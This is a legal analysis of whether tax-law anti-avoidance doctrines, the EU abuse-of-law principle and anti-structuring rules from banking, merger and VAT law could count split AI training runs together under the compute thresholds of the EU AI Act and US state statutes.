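Nobody could force the developer to withdraw its data or train on it, so the steps are separate under the binding-commitment test. Under the other step-transaction tests, they count as one transaction. The developer gave away data that had taken 2.0×10^24 FLOP to produce, and publishing it was pointless unless the developer then trained on it and left that compute out of its total. The Tax Adviser quotes a Tax Court description of such plans, in which a taxpayer travels from point A to point D with unnecessary stops at B and C. The court may disregard unnecessary stops, and the publication is such a stop.

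The economic substance test gives a less obvious result, because putting data online for a week can have a lasting effect. Other developers may have copied the data and may go on using it. But the test also requires a substantial purpose apart from the legal advantage, and the developer had none. If it had left the data online with documentation and a licence, it could more easily claim that it wanted others to use the data.

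A court could reach the same result from the guidelines alone. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because they may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reason does not apply to a developer that can easily recognise data it generated last week. This reasoning resembles Learned Hand's in *Gregory*, where he inferred the limits of an exemption from the reason for it. The data were also no longer public when the training began.

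Casper and colleagues suggest a rule that does not depend on the developer's motive. Regulators would exclude the compute behind free, open resources from other people, but would count the compute behind anything the same developer released within about six months before it began developing the model. The rule would also cover a developer that posts its own half-trained model online and then downloads it.

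### The later decision

When the developer finished the first stage, it had a product to sell and no commitment or plan to train further. All three step-transaction tests therefore treat the stages as separate. A tax case about land sales supports this result. According to Missouri Southern State University's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, a buyer held options on three parcels of a family company's land and could exercise each separately, depending on how much money Congress provided. The court refused to treat the sales as interdependent. A second training stage that depends on future experiments is similarly uncertain.

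The developer might therefore want to use the tests itself, citing the U.S. Tax Court's *Penrod* (1987) to argue that its two stages should not be added together. In that case, the court kept the steps separate because there was no earlier plan. The argument fails because the AI laws add up a developer's own stages whether or not there was a plan.

Tax law's tests do not close the gap that the EU rules leave when an unrelated developer does the later training. Suppose such a developer, B, downloads the open weights after five months and adds 2.5×10^24 FLOP for its own reasons. The total is 1.05×10^25 FLOP, but B is below the one-third line of about 2.7×10^24, and none of the tests would count its training together with the first developer's. Tax doctrine can deal with companies that only pretend to be independent, but it gives no reason to combine the work of companies that are in fact independent.

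### The smaller model

A developer who simply trains less to stay under the threshold takes no second step that a court could join to the first. The economic substance doctrine applies only where it is relevant, and judges have generally left ordinary choices alone, even though the American statute, read literally, requires a purpose other than avoidance and this developer had none.

If a court ignored the developer's decision to train a smaller model, it would also have to pretend that someone had performed another 2.5×10^24 operations. In *Esmark, Inc., et al. v. Comm* (1988), the tax authority tried to recast the way a company had disposed of its energy subsidiary. The U.S. Tax Court refused because the new version added steps that had never taken place, rather than only combining the actual ones.

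Yew and colleagues classify both the smaller model and the distilled one as avoision if they undermine the Act's aims. This classification is more useful to a legislator deciding where to set the threshold than to a judge, who needs to know which operations to add together.

### The argument for using the tests

The case for transferring these doctrines from tax to AI can be set out in four lines:

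1. The threshold aims at capable models.
2. The divided steps yield the same model as an undivided run.
3. The division has no purpose except to stay under the threshold.
4. The law should therefore count the steps together.

The claim about the threshold's aim is well supported in the EU, where the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. But compute is only evidence of capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) suggests that courts elsewhere could also use it as evidence, for example to help decide whether a developer could have foreseen a harm. Compute will sometimes be a poor guide to capability even if nobody manipulates it, so a capable model below the threshold does not prove that its developer was avoiding the threshold.

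Legislators also had other aims. California's review of its threshold must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, which is harder if a court can join the steps afterwards. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* treats technical inputs and measures of capability as different elements of a possible definition, each with advantages and disadvantages. The American states chose an input, so a court should hesitate to assume that they wanted a measure of capability.

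The sale and return, like the brief publication, yields the same model as a single run would. If A had never sold the model, the chips could have performed the same operations on the same weights. The discarded teacher is different, because a single run of 1.4×10^25 FLOP would have produced another model. Tax cases usually have a direct route for comparison. For example, United Mortgage could have given Mrs Gregory the Monitor shares as a dividend. Distillation has no obvious direct route. Training the student alone would probably produce a weaker model, and spending the whole budget on one large model would produce one that costs more to run.

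The claim about purpose is the hardest to prove. Developers pause between stages to see how a product sells before they spend more, and they distil models to make them cheaper to run. A court that examined a whole training plan would nearly always find a good engineering reason for it. It would learn more by examining the step that lowers the count. That step is the sale in the sale and return, and the week online in the brief publication, and neither contributes anything to the model.

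A court could ask whether the developer would have taken the step if the threshold had been ten times higher. The company's other projects may provide the answer. If the company also distils models that are nowhere near a threshold, it probably did not distil this one because of the law. But a company may have both an engineering reason and a wish to stay under the threshold, and then the court has to decide how important the engineering reason must be. The 15 per cent rule that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for fine-tuning avoids this problem because it depends on the amount of compute, not the motive.

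Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion follows only if a court may correct a proxy when someone exploits the difference between the proxy and what it stands for. That assumption risks covering the smaller model too. With a better training method, the developer's model at 9.5×10^24 FLOP may be as capable as the one it planned at 1.2×10^25, and the developer cut compute only because of the law. But using less compute is a real change, and the threshold expressly leaves developers free to make it. The argument for transfer can therefore work only if it is limited to operations that someone has performed.

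### What is the substance of a model?

In tax law, a judge who looks for the substance of a deal usually asks who owns the property, who bears the risk and where the money went. For an AI model, "substance" could mean the operations that shaped its weights, the capability that resulted or all the work that went into the project. These meanings differ widely when a developer uses a teacher model to train another model and then discards the teacher.

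| Meaning of substance | Figure for the student |
|---|---|
| Operations that trained its weights or wrote its private data | 5.0×10^24 FLOP |
| All operations in the project | 1.4×10^25 FLOP |
| Operations needed to reach the same capability from scratch, with a 60 per cent saving | 1.25×10^25 FLOP |
| The same, with a tenfold saving | 5.0×10^25 FLOP |

Pistillo and Villalobos use the term "adjusted compute" for the amount a model would have needed to reach the same performance without help from an earlier one. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute. The student's adjusted compute would then be

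5.0×10^24 / 0.4 = 1.25×10^25 FLOP.

The figure would be 5.0×10^25 with the tenfold saving at the top of their range and 5.0×10^24 with no saving. A developer could not know in advance which figure a court would accept.

Casper and colleagues prefer to count the whole project, including the teacher and the versions the developer tried and rejected. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million but left out the cost of training the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Counting the whole project makes it harder to move work into an exempt category. But they propose this for future standards, not as a reading of existing law. It would contradict the Commission's present guidelines, which exclude teachers and failed experiments.

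Capability is the best basis for a rule if danger is the only concern, since a model is no less dangerous to the public for having learned from a teacher model. Yew and colleagues give a parallel from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants that had similar qualities but fell outside the rules. Someone worried about the plants themselves would want to regulate both kinds.

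However, a court that adopted this meaning would turn the compute threshold into a capability test, which legislators had avoided because nobody can apply one before training. This meaning is also unnecessary in the EU, because the Commission can already designate a capable model below 10^25. The provider's extra duties then begin when it learns of the decision. If a court raised the compute total to reflect capability, those duties would reach back to when the model supposedly crossed the threshold. American states cannot designate models, so their courts would be more tempted to use capability, but the states' definitions refer only to computing power.

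The operations are therefore the better meaning. On this view, a court may count operations that were excluded only because of an artificial step, such as the sale or the brief publication. It may not add the teacher's training merely because the student is capable. The Commission's decision to count the teacher's outputs but not its training is partly a matter of convenience, since that training also shaped the student's weights indirectly. But a developer can find and apply this rule before it starts training.

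### Duties that come too late

When a tax court recharacterises a transaction, the taxpayer owes money and can pay it late with interest. An AI developer would instead have missed duties that were due before or soon after release. Suppose A releases the returned model in September 2026, and a court joins the steps in March 2028. A can then evaluate the model and write the missing documents, but it is too late to use the results to decide whether to release the model. If A published the weights, it also can't recall the copies.

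This difference gives courts reasons both for and against joining steps readily. The public loses more when one run is wrongly treated as several than a treasury loses when a payment is late. But a developer may learn that it has been breaching several duties for 18 months because a court disagreed with its reading of the rules. The court could reduce this unfairness by applying the duties only from the date of its decision, as happens with designation, though a developer that used an artificial step would then keep the benefit of the delay. An answer from the regulator before training begins would be much more useful here than in tax.

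Joining the steps also does not identify who must perform the duties. In the sale and return, A ends up with the model and releases it, so A is the natural choice. Suppose instead that B keeps the model and pays A a share of the income. In the EU, B could be the provider because it puts the finished model on the market. In California, a court would have to either treat B as having used the 9.0×10^25 operations that A performed before B was involved, or find that A had directed the whole run. The tax tests help decide how many transactions took place, but they do not establish either finding.

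Some of these problems arise because the laws attach duties to individual models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating developers instead, for example once their yearly spending on AI research or on compute passes a certain amount. A regulator would then not have to decide whether a teacher and a student were one model, since the same company paid for both. The regulator would still have to deal with the sale and return, because A could use B to keep part of the spending off its books.

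## Could a regulator or court apply such tests without a written rule?

In the EU, a regulator or court could probably apply such tests without a written rule, but only against artificial steps. Nobody may rely on EU law for abusive ends, and the Court of Justice applies this principle even where no legislature has written an anti-avoidance rule. The European Commission will seldom need the principle for AI models, because it can designate a model as carrying systemic risk regardless of its training compute. American courts have no general principle of this kind, and state officials cannot designate models.

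### Starch, call centres and holiday homes

The two-part test for abuse comes from a case about farm subsidies, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Emsland-Stärke GmbH v. Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2000). In 1987 a German company exported starch products to Switzerland and collected export refunds, a subsidy for selling farm products abroad. The Swiss buyers were two companies with the same address and managers. They immediately sent the goods, unaltered, to Germany and Italy and paid import duties much lower than the refunds. German customs demanded about 320,000 marks from the exporter.

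Emsland-Stärke had met every formal condition, since the goods had left the Community and cleared Swiss customs. The Court held that the company could still lose the refunds if the German court found two elements. The objective element is that the purpose of the rules has not been achieved, despite formal compliance. The subjective element is an intention to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it, which collusion between exporter and buyer could prove. The company's objection that its buyers had brought the goods back failed because the company itself had received the refunds.

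The Court extended the principle to value added tax in *Halifax plc, Leeds Permanent Development Services Ltd and County Wide Property Investments* (2006). Halifax, a bank, needed four call centres. A business can normally reclaim VAT on its costs only if its own sales are taxable, and most banking services are exempt, so Halifax could recover less than 5 per cent of its VAT. It routed the building work through subsidiaries that could reclaim the tax in full, one of which claimed almost £6.7 million for one month.

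The Court accepted that the subsidiaries had made real supplies and that businesses may choose a structure that limits their tax. It called a practice abusive only if the tax advantage goes against the purpose of the rules and objective factors show that the advantage was the essential aim. The case summary *Halifax plc etc v Commissioners of Customs and Excise* quotes the Advocate General, who advises the Court, as writing that this aim "must not be confused with the subjective intention of the participants". An internal message about staying below 10^25 FLOP would therefore matter less than whether splitting the training had any other use.

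In *Halifax*, the Court also said that the prohibition does not apply where an activity may have an explanation other than the tax advantage. But two years later, in *Part Service*, it held that a practice can be abusive if the tax advantage is its main explanation, even if it also served purposes such as marketing or organisation, according to Diritti Comparati's *The principle of the prohibition of abusive practices*. A developer with a minor engineering reason for a step could therefore still lose.

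Three Irish property owners then tested whether the principle needs national legislation. Edward Cussens and his partners had built 15 holiday homes. In March 2002 they leased the homes to an associated company for 20 years, and the company leased them back for two years. The parties cancelled both leases within a month, and the owners sold the homes in May. Irish law charged VAT only on the first supply, the long lease, so none was due on the sales.

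Ireland had no written rule against such arrangements, but the Court held that none was necessary. Its press release, *The prohibition of abusive practices in the sphere of VAT is applicable* (2017), describes a general principle that covers rights and advantages under the Treaties, regulations and directives. *Prohibition of abusive practices as a "general principle" of EU law* notes that the Grand Chamber, which hears the Court's more important cases, has since confirmed the principle in *Altun* and *N Luxembourg 1*. *Altun* concerned social security certificates, so the principle extends beyond tax.

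The Court also told the Irish judges to consider the aim of the leases separately from the sales that followed. That supports examining only the step that lowers a compute total, such as the week online in the brief publication example, even if the developer had good reasons for training the model.

### Can a developer abuse a law that it says does not apply?

The AI Act is a regulation, so the principle can apply to it, but applying it is difficult because the Court speaks of rights and advantages. Emsland-Stärke wanted a subsidy and Halifax's subsidiaries wanted a refund, whereas a developer below the threshold asks the European Commission for nothing. It says that its model does not exceed 10^25 FLOP and that no duty arose.

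*Cussens* is the Commission's best precedent, because the property owners in that case also argued that no liability had arisen. The Irish Supreme Court framed its question to the Court of Justice in those terms, as VATupdate records. The Court of Justice treated the owners' freedom from tax as an exemption that Irish courts could refuse. It added that once the Irish courts disregarded the leases, the sales could be taxed under existing Irish provisions. By the same reasoning, the Commission could disregard the week in which the developer's data were online. The compute spent generating the data would then put the total above the threshold, where Articles 51 and 52 already impose the duty.

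The developer could answer that staying below a trigger is different from claiming an exemption, because the sale of a new building normally carries VAT unless an exemption applies, whereas an AI model has no systemic-risk duties unless something triggers them. This answer is strong if the developer never performed the extra operations, but weaker if it performed them and then moved them into an excluded category, since the exclusion for public synthetic data works much like an exemption.

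The developer could also deny that it had defeated the Act's purpose. *Recital 111* describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", the threshold as "initial", and designation as a complement to it. The legislators therefore expected some capable models to fall below the threshold and provided for them. The European Commission would reply that the legislators provided for models that the compute count misses by accident, and that a provider who distorts the count should not benefit from the gap.

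No court has ruled on this. Most likely, the principle applies to the AI Act but would change the outcome in few cases. It would probably succeed against the brief publication. It might also help against a sale and return in which A has only an option to buy the model back, because *Emsland-Stärke* allows a court to consider collusion and close links between the companies. Like the tax tests, it would rarely work against distillation that makes a model cheaper to run, and it would not affect an independent company that continues training open weights for its own reasons.

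### Losing the advantage without a fine

Emsland-Stärke argued that a general principle was too vague a basis for making it repay its refunds. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that only a penalty needs "a clear and unambiguous legal basis", and that repayment followed from the finding that the company had artificially created the conditions for the refunds. In *Halifax*, the Court repeated this and added that the authorities must restore the position that would have existed without the abuse, which includes giving credit for any tax the business paid only because of its scheme.

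An AI developer has no subsidy to repay, but it would have to meet the duties it would have had without the artificial step. It would have to give notice of its model, evaluate it and reduce its risks. These duties are not a punishment, even though they may cost more than a modest fine.

The Commission might also want to fine the developer for the notice it never sent, using Article 101 of the AI Act as the written basis. The developer would reply that the article covers breaches of the Act, and that it committed no breach until the Commission redefined the facts. The developer has the better argument if it hid nothing, but that argument would not protect it if it ignored its duties after the decision. If it had lied about when the data were online, the Commission could fine it for the false answer without relying on abuse.

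Treating penalties separately only partly answers the objection from legal certainty. In *Halifax*, the Court said that people must be able to foresee how a law applies, especially when it has financial consequences. Yet in *Cussens* it allowed the principle to be applied to leases signed four years before *Halifax*, because the Court's interpretation of a law normally applies from the date the law took effect. *Abuse of EU VAT Law* finds a tension between the principle, legal certainty and the freedom to structure a business. A judgment in 2029 could mean that a developer had owed duties for three years on a model released in 2026.

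### Designation needs no proof of purpose

The Commission can avoid most of these arguments by designating the model as one with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model carries systemic risk if the Commission decides that it has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. Article 52(4) lets the Commission decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

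The decision rests on the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the compute used for training, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. If the Commission lacks a FLOP figure, it can use estimates of the training's cost, duration or energy consumption. Other criteria cover the model's benchmark performance, autonomy, access to tools, and users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

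Under these criteria, the Commission has to show what the model can do or how far it reaches. It need not prove that a publication was a pretence or that two companies colluded, because none of the criteria concerns the developer's motives. The Commission can also test the model's capabilities itself. Mondaq notes that the AI Office may evaluate a model under Article 92 if the information it has gathered is insufficient.

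Proving equivalence could still be difficult, because the standard rises as the most advanced models improve. A developer that splits a run to stay just below 10^25 may have a model far weaker than the leading ones, some of which used many times more compute. The presumption would have covered the model if its compute total had been slightly higher, but the Commission might be unable to designate it on capabilities alone. Recital 111 offers a lower standard, capabilities or impact equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold". The developer would answer that a recital cannot override an article, and the Commission might then have to rely on the number of users.

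The start of the duties depends on the route the Commission takes:

| | Designation on the Annex XIII criteria | Designation after a missed notification |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) | Article 52(1) |
| What the Commission must show | Equivalent capabilities or impact | The model met the condition for high-impact capabilities, usually by passing 10^25 FLOP |
| When duties begin | When the provider learns of the decision | When the model met the condition |
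| Fine for not notifying | No | Possible |

Suppose a developer releases the model in the brief-publication example on 1 October 2026, and the Commission notifies the developer on 1 March 2027 that it has designated the model under Annex XIII. The developer's additional duties would start in March. If the Commission proved that total training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the duties would have started before the release. Relying on designation therefore means giving up at least five months of duties, but the Commission does not have to win a dispute about synthetic data.

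A provider that disagrees with a designation under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. One possible reason is that newer models are far more capable than its own.

The Commission's power to designate a model does not close the gap for an independent modifier below the one-third line, because the Commission must still establish that the modifier is the model's provider. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* confirms only that the power covers models that the Commission did not previously know about or that a provider failed to notify.

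### How far the guidelines bind

The one-third line and the exclusion for distillation teachers come from European Commission guidelines, which do not bind providers or the Court of Justice. A provider may argue for a lower count than the Commission accepts, and the Court may require a higher one. The Commission has less freedom to depart from the guidelines. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about competition fines, the Court held that the Commission must have reasons compatible with equal treatment to depart from its own published rules of practice in an individual case.

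A developer that leaves out a teacher's compute today is therefore fairly safe from a fine, even if the Court later decides that "cumulative" includes it. A developer that publishes data only briefly is less protected, because the Commission says that every case needs its own assessment and could explain that data withdrawn after a week were never publicly accessible in the sense it intended.

### Obstacles in American courts

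American courts developed the tax doctrines over decades of tax cases, and no state legislature has extended them to AI. A state attorney general who wanted a court to treat two training runs as one would have to find support in the AI statute itself.

American judges start with a statute's words, and the U.S. Supreme Court has become reluctant to let a general purpose override them. A definition based on a number leaves little to interpret. State courts decide what state statutes mean, and their own methods may give purpose more weight. California's Civil Code contains the maxim "The law respects form less than substance," but its maxims are meant to help judges apply that code. SB 53 belongs to the Business and Professions Code, so the attorney general could cite the maxim only as a general guide.

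Due process also requires fair notice of what a law forbids. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters, including fines of about $1.24 million on ABC stations, because the regulator had changed its indecency policy after the broadcasts. A developer that relied on the literal definition of a frontier developer could make a similar argument if the attorney general announced a rule about combining training runs only when suing it.

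Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. California's penalties under SB 53 are civil, so lenity may not apply directly, but courts have read civil penalties narrowly too. In *Commissioner v. Acker* (1959), a taxpayer failed to file an estimate of his income tax. The tax authority treated the missing estimate as an estimate of zero and added a second penalty for underestimating. The Supreme Court rejected the second penalty because the statute did not plainly impose it. Even in tax cases, courts have been less willing to rely on a legal fiction when the result is a penalty.

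The nearest American precedents for splitting something to stay under a threshold concern cash. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, but before 1986 no statute expressly forbade customers to split them. In *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983), one federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had bought cashier's cheques in smaller amounts from several banks. Another appeals court reversed a similar conviction in *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), because the law did not give customers notice of any duty. Federal judges disagreed about a simple arrangement with a clear purpose, and a divided training run is harder to classify.

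A regulator also cannot count on a court accepting its reading of a statute. For 40 years, federal courts deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Federal judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute on agency procedure, so it does not control how state courts treat state agencies. California's Supreme Court had already held in *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998) that an agency's interpretation deserves only as much weight as its expertise and care justify. New York courts give little deference on a pure question of statutory wording, while Illinois courts have traditionally given more. A judge in any of these states would need little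 technical help to decide whether two subsidiaries are one "person".

### Looking to substance outside tax

In other fields, American courts sometimes look past the legal form of a transaction. In *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), a Florida company sold strips of citrus grove, while a sister company offered buyers contracts to cultivate and harvest them. Most of the buyers lived elsewhere and knew nothing about growing fruit. On paper they bought land and, if they wished, a service. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the offers together, looked at their economic reality, and found that the companies were selling an investment contract, which securities law required them to register. The Court reached this result even though some buyers had declined the service.

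Antitrust law has a closer example for divided companies. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under the Sherman Act, because in substance they are one enterprise. A California regulator could reason the same way and treat two subsidiaries that each train half a model as a single developer. But in *Copperweld* this reasoning freed the companies from liability, and SB 53 counts affiliates together only when measuring revenue.

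Both cases depended on the meaning of broad terms. Congress left "investment contract" undefined, and a conspiracy requires more than one independent actor. When a statute uses a more definite term, the Court is less inclined to consider substance. In *Landreth Timber Co. v. Landreth* (1985), the buyer of all the shares in a sawmill company sued under securities law. The lower courts thought the deal was really the sale of a business, but the Supreme Court held that ordinary shares are securities and did not examine the economic reality of the sale.

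A threshold of 10^26 operations resembles the shares in *Landreth* more than the groves in *Howey*, because a number leaves little room for interpretation. Some of the words around it are more open, including "use", "initiate" and "material modifications". A court that wanted to apply the statute to an artificial sale and return could plausibly hold that A had used B's computing power, since A controlled the whole plan. The court would not need a separate doctrine, because it would be interpreting the statute in light of the facts, much as Learned Hand interpreted "reorganization". The argument would fail if A and B were really independent.

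### Who can change the numbers

The European Commission says a delegated act could add EU thresholds as well as change the present one, so it could conceivably set a lower threshold for distilled models. It could also update the criteria in Annex XIII. The European Parliament and the Council would then have three months to object, and either could extend that period by another three. The power covers thresholds, benchmarks and indicators but does not clearly extend to redefining a provider, so the Commission may be unable to use it to make an independent modifier responsible for the finished model. The Commission can revise its guidelines faster, but they must stay within the meaning of the Act.

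California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but only the legislature can adopt them. If the department makes its first recommendation on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passes an ordinary bill that year, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect at once but needs a two-thirds majority in each house.

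In New York and Illinois, the 10^26 figure is also in the statute, so changing it would ordinarily take a bill. An official with rulemaking power can explain how to apply a definition but cannot replace a number the legislature chose. A legislature can act quickly, as New York's did when it rewrote the RAISE Act, which the governor signed about three months after the original. But a developer could still plan, train and release a model in less time than a contested bill would take.

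## What would a written rule against splitting training runs say?

A workable rule would add up most compute automatically and consider the developer's purpose only for splits that this addition doesn't catch. Legislators in other fields have used both methods against people who split something to stay under a threshold. Aggregation rules add certain amounts together regardless of why someone separated them, while purpose rules disregard or forbid divisions made to escape a duty.

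### Cash deposits

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. eCFR's *Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. Two deposits of $6,000 at different branches on the same day therefore count as $12,000, even if the customer wasn't trying to avoid the report. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires other businesses that receive cash to add up payments in related transactions over 12 months.

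A customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Tuesday stays under the bank's daily reporting threshold. According to *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, guidance from the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, FinCEN, the bank need not add these deposits together, but they are still illegal structuring if the customer meant to avoid the report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The regulatory definition, which the bank supervisors' council FFIEC reproduces, covers any amount, over any number of days and banks, by one person or several, so only the purpose distinguishes structuring from ordinary banking.

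In *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much the government must prove about that purpose. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him that it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for $9,500 each. He admitted that he wanted to avoid the banks' reports but denied knowing that splitting the money was itself a crime.

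The Court reversed his conviction five to four. Congress had set criminal penalties for "willfully violating" the ban, and the majority held that this required proof that Ratzlaf knew his conduct was illegal. It called structuring "not inevitably nefarious" and described a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week because she fears a report will lead to a tax audit. Others might fear burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The majority also cited an 1873 case about a two-cent tax on cheques of $20 or more, in which the Court had said that a person could lawfully pay a $20 debt with two $10 cheques. The dissenters answered that anyone who splits cash to escape a report already knows the law regulates such transactions.

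Congress sided with the dissenters within the year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction* explains that Congress removed the wilfulness requirement from the structuring offence, so since 23 September 1994 prosecutors have had to prove only the purpose of evading the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The shopkeeper in the Court's example would now be committing a crime by avoiding a report, which was lawful for her before the change, even though she earned her money honestly and has no duty to report anything herself.

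The rule against splitting cash deposits is too harsh a model for AI training. Seferis and Fist compare compute structuring to splitting cash, but a cash customer rarely has a good reason to make many deposits just below $10,000, while developers have good reasons for nearly every way of dividing a run. A purpose rule for compute should change what counts toward the threshold and leave punishment to the existing rules on missing and false reports.

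### Mergers

American merger law has such a rule. Companies planning a large acquisition must notify the government under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act and wait before completing it. Under Rule 801.90, transactions or devices used to avoid this duty "shall be disregarded", and regulators must apply the Act to "the substance of the transaction".

In an example the Federal Trade Commission published with the rule (FTC, 2010), a company wants to sell a chain of twenty hardware stores when the reporting threshold is $50 million. The parties sign five contracts for four stores each, at $12 million per contract, and complete them on five successive days. Each contract is below the threshold, but because the parties appear to have split the sale to avoid reporting, the rule treats the contracts as one sale for $60 million. The rule sets no period within which the steps must occur.

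In 2016 Toshiba urgently needed the money from selling its medical business to Canon and could not wait for antitrust clearance. Canon paid about $6 billion for one non-voting share and a set of options, while a company created for the purpose bought the voting shares for $900 and held them until clearance came. The two companies later paid $2.5 million each to settle the government's claim. They had a legitimate reason for wanting speed, but FTC staff said this did not help them. The staff's test is whether the benefit of the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba got its money early only because nobody had filed, whereas a tax saving unrelated to the filing would have been treated differently.

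This test would sort divided training runs fairly well, since it would accept most distillation and catch the brief publication of synthetic data.

The merger rule also permits real reductions in the size of a deal. The FTC accepts that a buyer who stays below the threshold commits no violation, even if it did so to escape review, because the purchase is below the threshold in substance too. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) says the same of parties who price a deal just under the threshold. By that reasoning, a developer could cut its planned run to 9.5×10^24 FLOP without violating a purpose rule.

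HSF Kramer, a law firm, thinks the staff's single question is too simple, and looks for signs such as full payment before filing, hidden agency or ownership that shifts after clearance. Some of its cases are much like the sale and return of a model. In the 1980s, investors had banks buy shares that the investors would have had to file to buy themselves. Each side could later use an option to move the shares to the investor. The government treated the banks as the investors' agents, so an option gave no more protection than a firm promise.

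The limits of the rule are still disputed. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a chip designer, and hired its founder and core engineers. Neither a non-exclusive licence nor hiring staff requires a filing. Two US senators asked Nvidia whether it had chosen this structure to avoid scrutiny, but HSF Kramer argues that the rule should not apply, since Groq continues to operate and can license its technology to others. A purpose rule for compute would lead to similar arguments about licences to model weights.

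### Platforms, building sites and pubs

The closest European precedent is in the Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms. Like the AI Act, it presumes that companies above certain thresholds need special rules, and it lets the European Commission designate companies below them. Article 13 forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to circumvent those thresholds, whether by contract, by technical means or in any other way. The Commission can still designate a company that does this.

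The Commission may also demand any information it needs from a company it suspects of splitting services. A company can be fined up to 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover for giving a misleading answer or for failing to notify the Commission that it has met the thresholds. The ban therefore helps the Commission investigate a split as well as disregard it. A similar power for AI training should also cover contractors and cloud companies, which the AI Act's information requests do not reach.

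Tax treaties can counter splitting by adding the parts together. Under many treaties, a foreign builder owes local tax on its profits only if a project lasts longer than a set period, often 12 months. Article 14 of the OECD's 2016 multilateral tax convention adds up the time that closely related companies spend on connected work at the same site, if each works there for more than 30 days. If a builder works for eight months and its subsidiary for six, the total is 14 months, regardless of why they divided the contract. Companies are closely related if one controls the other, if the same persons control both, or if one owner holds more than half of each. Countries may opt out of Article 14. A separate article of the convention contains a general test of purpose.

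Britain's VAT rule against splitting a business no longer requires proof of purpose. A business must normally register for VAT if its taxable sales over 12 months exceed £90,000. Suppose a couple runs a pub as two separate businesses, one selling £60,000 of drinks a year and the other £50,000 of food. The tax authority can direct that they be treated as one if there is an "artificial separation of business activities". It considers their financial, economic and organisational links, such as a shared bank account, premises or staff. Until 1997 it also had to show that avoiding VAT was one of the couple's main reasons for the split. The direction takes effect from its own date or later, so it does not make the couple owe VAT for earlier years.

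| Rule | What it joins | Period | Persons | Must purpose be proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cash reports by banks | Cash in or cash out | One business day | The same person, or others acting for that person | No |
| US cash structuring | Transactions of any size | None | One person or several together | Yes |
| US merger rule 801.90 | Steps of one acquisition | None | The parties to the deal | Yes |
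| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 13 | Parts of a platform's services | That of the size figures | The company and its group | Yes, for the ban |
| OECD convention, Article 14 | Time on one building site | The life of the project | Closely related companies | No |
| UK VAT | Sales of linked businesses | 12 months | Persons with close links | No, since 1997 |

The rules that require no proof of purpose work because they specify what to add up and which people to include. The rules that do require it can reach arrangements nobody listed in advance, but the regulator has more to prove. Compute is well suited to addition because a definite number of operations goes into training a set of weights, but it is hard to decide whose operations to add.

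### Two attempts nearer to hand

In 2012, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, wrote an anti-evasion rule for swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments linked to something such as an interest rate. Under the rule, a contract "willfully structured to evade" the swaps law counts as a swap, and its label alone does not decide whether it is one. In explaining the rule, the Commission discussed tax precedent and said it would consider whether the parties had a legitimate business purpose. It would not treat someone as evading the law merely for considering the cost of regulation.

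That last point would be valuable in an AI rule, since every competent developer will calculate what crossing the threshold would cost. The word "willfully" is less useful, because it would reopen the kind of dispute that Ratzlaf won. It fits better in a rule that makes splitting unlawful than in one that only corrects a compute total.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable in some cases. The companies must have designed their structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability", and the structure must have threatened to frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or an injunction. The clause would have determined who was liable for a violation, but it would not have added one subsidiary's training compute to another's. If two affiliates had each stayed below the threshold, there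 would have been no violation for which to hold them jointly liable.

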